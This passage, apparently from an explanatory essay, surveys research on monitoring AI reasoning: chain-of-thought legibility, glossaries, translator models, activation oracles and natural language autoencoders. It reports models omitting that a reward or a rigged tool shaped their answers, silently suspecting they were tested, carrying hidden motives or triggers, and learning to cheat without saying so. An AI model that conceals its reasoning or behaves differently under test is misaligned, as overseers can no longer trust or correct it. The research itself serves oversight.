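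OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Korbak attributed this to models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in architecture. According to Gizmodo, he called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy "that has no good substitute now".

Anthropic is similarly concerned that monitoring may become less effective because more of a model's thinking does not appear in the text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could do this while using every word in its ordinary sense, so less effective monitoring is not in itself evidence of a private vocabulary.

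### Readable reasoning can also mislead

Illegible reasoning is hard to follow. Unfaithful reasoning can be clear, but it gives a false impression of why the model acted as it did. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 showed that legibility and faithfulness need not change together.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its general instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

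In another test, the same model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model replied 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed. The reply was correct and easy to read, but it gave a false impression of how the model got its answer.

In either case, the text never contained the missing information, so a better translation would not recover it. Overseers need other evidence, such as the model's activations or its behaviour under slightly different conditions. Translation is useful when a model writes something down in words that people misunderstand.

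### Compiling a glossary

The most direct way to recover a word's meaning is to collect many uses of it and propose a meaning based on what was happening each time. Researchers test that meaning by predicting where the word will appear in new transcripts. They then replace the word with the proposed meaning and check whether the model behaves as before.

This works best with enough cases in which the proposed meaning and the ordinary one give different answers. Suppose 80% of the journeys that the rail model calls "tidy" also happen to have few changes. The chance that every example in a random sample of these journeys fits the wrong reading, "few changes", is about 11% with ten examples (0.8¹⁰) and about 0.1% with 30. Researchers can save time by constructing journeys with many changes and long connections.

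People can compile partial glossaries for real models, as o3's "watchers" and Mythos 5's card notation show, but these cover only words that someone already suspects of having a private meaning. Glossaries also go out of date. One compiled early in o3's training would probably have missed the later use of "watchers" to mean graders, and each new model may need its own.

A glossary could also help automated monitors. Researchers could run OpenAI's evaluations twice, giving the monitor a list of suspected meanings the second time. If its score rose, it had probably been misreading some of the words. A third run with false definitions would show whether the score rose only because the monitor expected odd usage and read more carefully.

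### Asking another model to translate

Another language model can rewrite a difficult transcript in plain English much faster than a person can. This probably helps most with compressed or mixed-language transcripts, since models read BabelTele's dense notation better than university students did. More capable monitors also did better in OpenAI's tests, so a stronger translator may notice connections that a weaker one misses.

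Translators have more trouble with words that look ordinary. A translator would probably leave "The route is tidy" as it is, because nothing in it obviously needs changing. Translators may also fill gaps with a plausible story. ChatGPT's translation of the "three cold hands" sentence was fluent but missed that the reviewers were independent, and someone who saw only the translation would not have known.

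A fluent translation therefore needs the same replacement test as a glossary entry. If the original model makes the same decisions at about the same rate when it continues from the translation, the translation probably preserved the information the model was using. A translation can pass this test and still describe the wrong belief, as Andreas and colleagues' hexagon example shows. Having the model use the translation for several tasks would make such an error easier to detect.

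### Asking the model itself

OpenAI tested whether follow-up questions make models easier to monitor, using four reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. After a model answered, researchers kept the original conversation and reasoning in place and asked, for example, whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. On average, the questions made monitoring more accurate, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Asking repeatedly helped further.

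Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, and monitors that saw only the reply improved less. OpenAI infers that models are not forthcoming in their answers but reveal more while thinking about how to respond. Follow-up questions are therefore less useful to people who see only the replies, as most users do.

The questions were about what the models had done, and OpenAI did not test whether models can define their own unusual words. Existing attempts are discouraging, since Gemma invented an etymology for its new token and o3 failed to explain its own vocabulary. A model's reasoning about a follow-up question might also contain the same shifted words as the original reasoning. A model that gives a sensible definition may have inferred it from the transcript, as an outside reader would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question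 lets a model combine clues it had not combined when it first acted, and that the method relies on the model to answer honestly.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can avoid relying on the model's own words by translating its activations. Some tools, such as the Jacobian lens, return single words for the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, partly because it filters out spurious words. But if a concept has no word in the model's vocabulary, these tools can show only the words closest to it.

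According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, earlier work with this lens suggests that models have a small workspace of concepts that they can put into words and use for reasoning in several steps, while other processing is more automatic. If so, the concepts most relevant to deliberate reasoning may also be the easiest to name, and concepts without names could be more common in the automatic processing that the lens doesn't show.

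Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations. *LatentQA* introduced one because ordinary probes, which return a number or a single token, capture only a limited range of behaviour. Researchers train an oracle on activations paired with questions and known answers. For example, they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to describe what the model is doing. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes tests of oracles in unfamiliar settings, including the discovery of misalignment that researchers had introduced through further training.

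An oracle's answers can depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. An oracle can also make up an answer based on cues in the question. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers note that their training data was narrow, which probably made both problems worse.

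**Natural language autoencoders.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require known answers. They train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

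loss = E[ ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² ]

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. The researchers report success as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains:

share explained = 1 − loss / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

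This loss does not require the description to make sense to people. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, and they seem to have done so in some early experiments, where the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions continued to improve. The experiments did not test whether individual tokens in the garbled text had consistent meanings.

To prevent this, they first trained both networks on another Claude model's readable summaries of text. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The descriptions stayed readable, although the writing got worse during training.

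Readable descriptions could still contain a hidden code, so the researchers paraphrased them, translated them into French and reordered their points. If the reconstructor had relied on a code in their exact wording, these changes should have made reconstruction much worse. They made it only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training. The descriptions therefore seem to convey most of their information through ordinary meaning.

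### What the translated activations revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

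The researchers also tested whether editing the descriptions changes what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations along the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In the test with odd and even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give the odd number that the user wanted. These changes in behavior are stronger evidence for a description than its plausibility alone.

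The method also suggests that models often suspect a test without saying so. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. These percentages are useful mainly for comparison, because the researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens produced such a description. Sampling more tokens would probably have raised all the figures.

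In another experiment, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive behind a deliberately misaligned model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the model's training data, investigators succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, so most attempts failed even with the autoencoders.

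All of these discoveries concern ideas that the models left unspoken but that people can name easily, such as Russian, a reward or a test. Natural language autoencoders are therefore much better tested as a way to recover such omissions than as a way to recover private concepts.

If a concept has no word, the verbalizer might describe it in a roundabout way, leave it out, or replace it with the closest familiar idea. An omission might hardly affect the score, since even the best systems leave at least a fifth of the variation unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

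The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, one description mentioned a historical source that was not in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several tokens. Researchers can check details about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in this way, so they look for supporting evidence from other methods.

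The compute required is another obstacle. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take around five million. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 powerful chips, not counting the initial training on summaries.

Anthropic has nevertheless used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the likely decline in monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on explaining models completely, but now gives more priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. A translator can help improve safety on that timescale if it finds enough problems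 to be worth using, even if it misses many of the model's concepts.

Researchers may eventually combine translation with experiments. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an overseer model on the results of many experiments on another model, so that the overseer can answer questions such as whether a chain of thought contributes to an answer. The proposal has no results yet. An overseer trained this way might learn that "tidy" changes the other model's behaviour while "neat" does not, which it could not learn from ordinary English alone.

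### Teaching people a machine's concept

People may be able to learn a concept even if no existing word fits it. The best evidence comes from the AlphaZero study that Schut and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025. They looked for directions in the chess program's activations that distinguished its preferred lines of play from weaker ones, then kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another neural network could learn from examples.

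Four grandmasters first tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. They did not need a name or definition for a concept to use it.

This shows that experts can learn a concept that is unfamiliar to them. But the researchers had selected concepts that were teachable, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The students were also exceptional. Hewitt and colleagues note that each of the four had won a world championship title.

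Chess also makes teaching easier, because a strong program can show which move is better and provide as many examples as a student needs. The right answer is much less clear for a concept that a language model uses while writing a report or planning a project. A safety team would also need to learn the concept before the next version of the model changed it. Still, the study suggests a useful test for a supposedly alien word. Researchers could show people examples of its use, without a definition, then ask them to predict where the model will use it next.

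### Training a model to write clearly

Developers can train a model to reason clearly, rather than translating its reasoning afterwards. They can start from carefully edited examples, as DeepSeek did with R1, or reward readable text, as DeepSeek did with its reward for keeping to one language. If this works, people and monitors can follow the reasoning without special tools and more easily notice anything unusual.

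Natural language autoencoders provide some evidence that early training in clear writing can have a lasting effect. Initial training on summaries and a penalty on drift kept the descriptions readable through later training that rewarded only reconstruction. But the verbalizer's entire task was to convey information to a reader. A chain of thought has no such reader, and a model could write clear text when required without using it to reach its answer.

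Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.1 for clarity. A model earns 1.1 points if it solves a problem in its activations and then writes out a clear textbook solution. It also earns 1.1 if it uses the textbook solution to solve the problem. If it relies on a clumsy shorthand with a clarity score of 0.03, it earns 1.03. Both clear solutions earn more than the shorthand, but the reward is the same whether or not a clear solution reflects the model's computation.

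Training on the content of the reasoning carries a further risk. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without saying so. OpenAI argues that chains of thought are informative partly because models can write in them without punishment. On its alignment blog, the company says monitoring depends on reasoning that is both informative and legible, so it tries to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought.

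A reward for grammar or for using a single language is less directly connected to misbehaviour than a penalty for admitting misbehaviour, so it might do less harm. That depends on what the grader notices. Later training on o3's chains of thought seems to have made them stranger, which gives reason to doubt that developers can always predict the effect.

Mild pressure to write clearly is easiest to justify when a model is already drifting towards text that nobody can follow, because an informative chain of thought is of little use if overseers can't extract the information in time. For a model that already writes clearly, there is less to gain, and the risk of making its reasoning less informative matters more. Starting training with clear examples seems safer than rewarding clarity throughout, because it shapes the model's initial habits without continually rewarding how its reasoning looks.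 But later training may gradually undo those habits.

Developers could find out which effect dominates by training two copies of a model that differ only in the reward for clarity. For the reward to count as a success, monitors should also be better at predicting the behaviour of the copy with the higher legibility score, and changing the important steps in its reasoning should change its answers at least as often as in the other copy. OpenAI has published results from its monitorability suite for several models going back to o3, along with datasets and code, so other developers could run at least part of this comparison on their own models.
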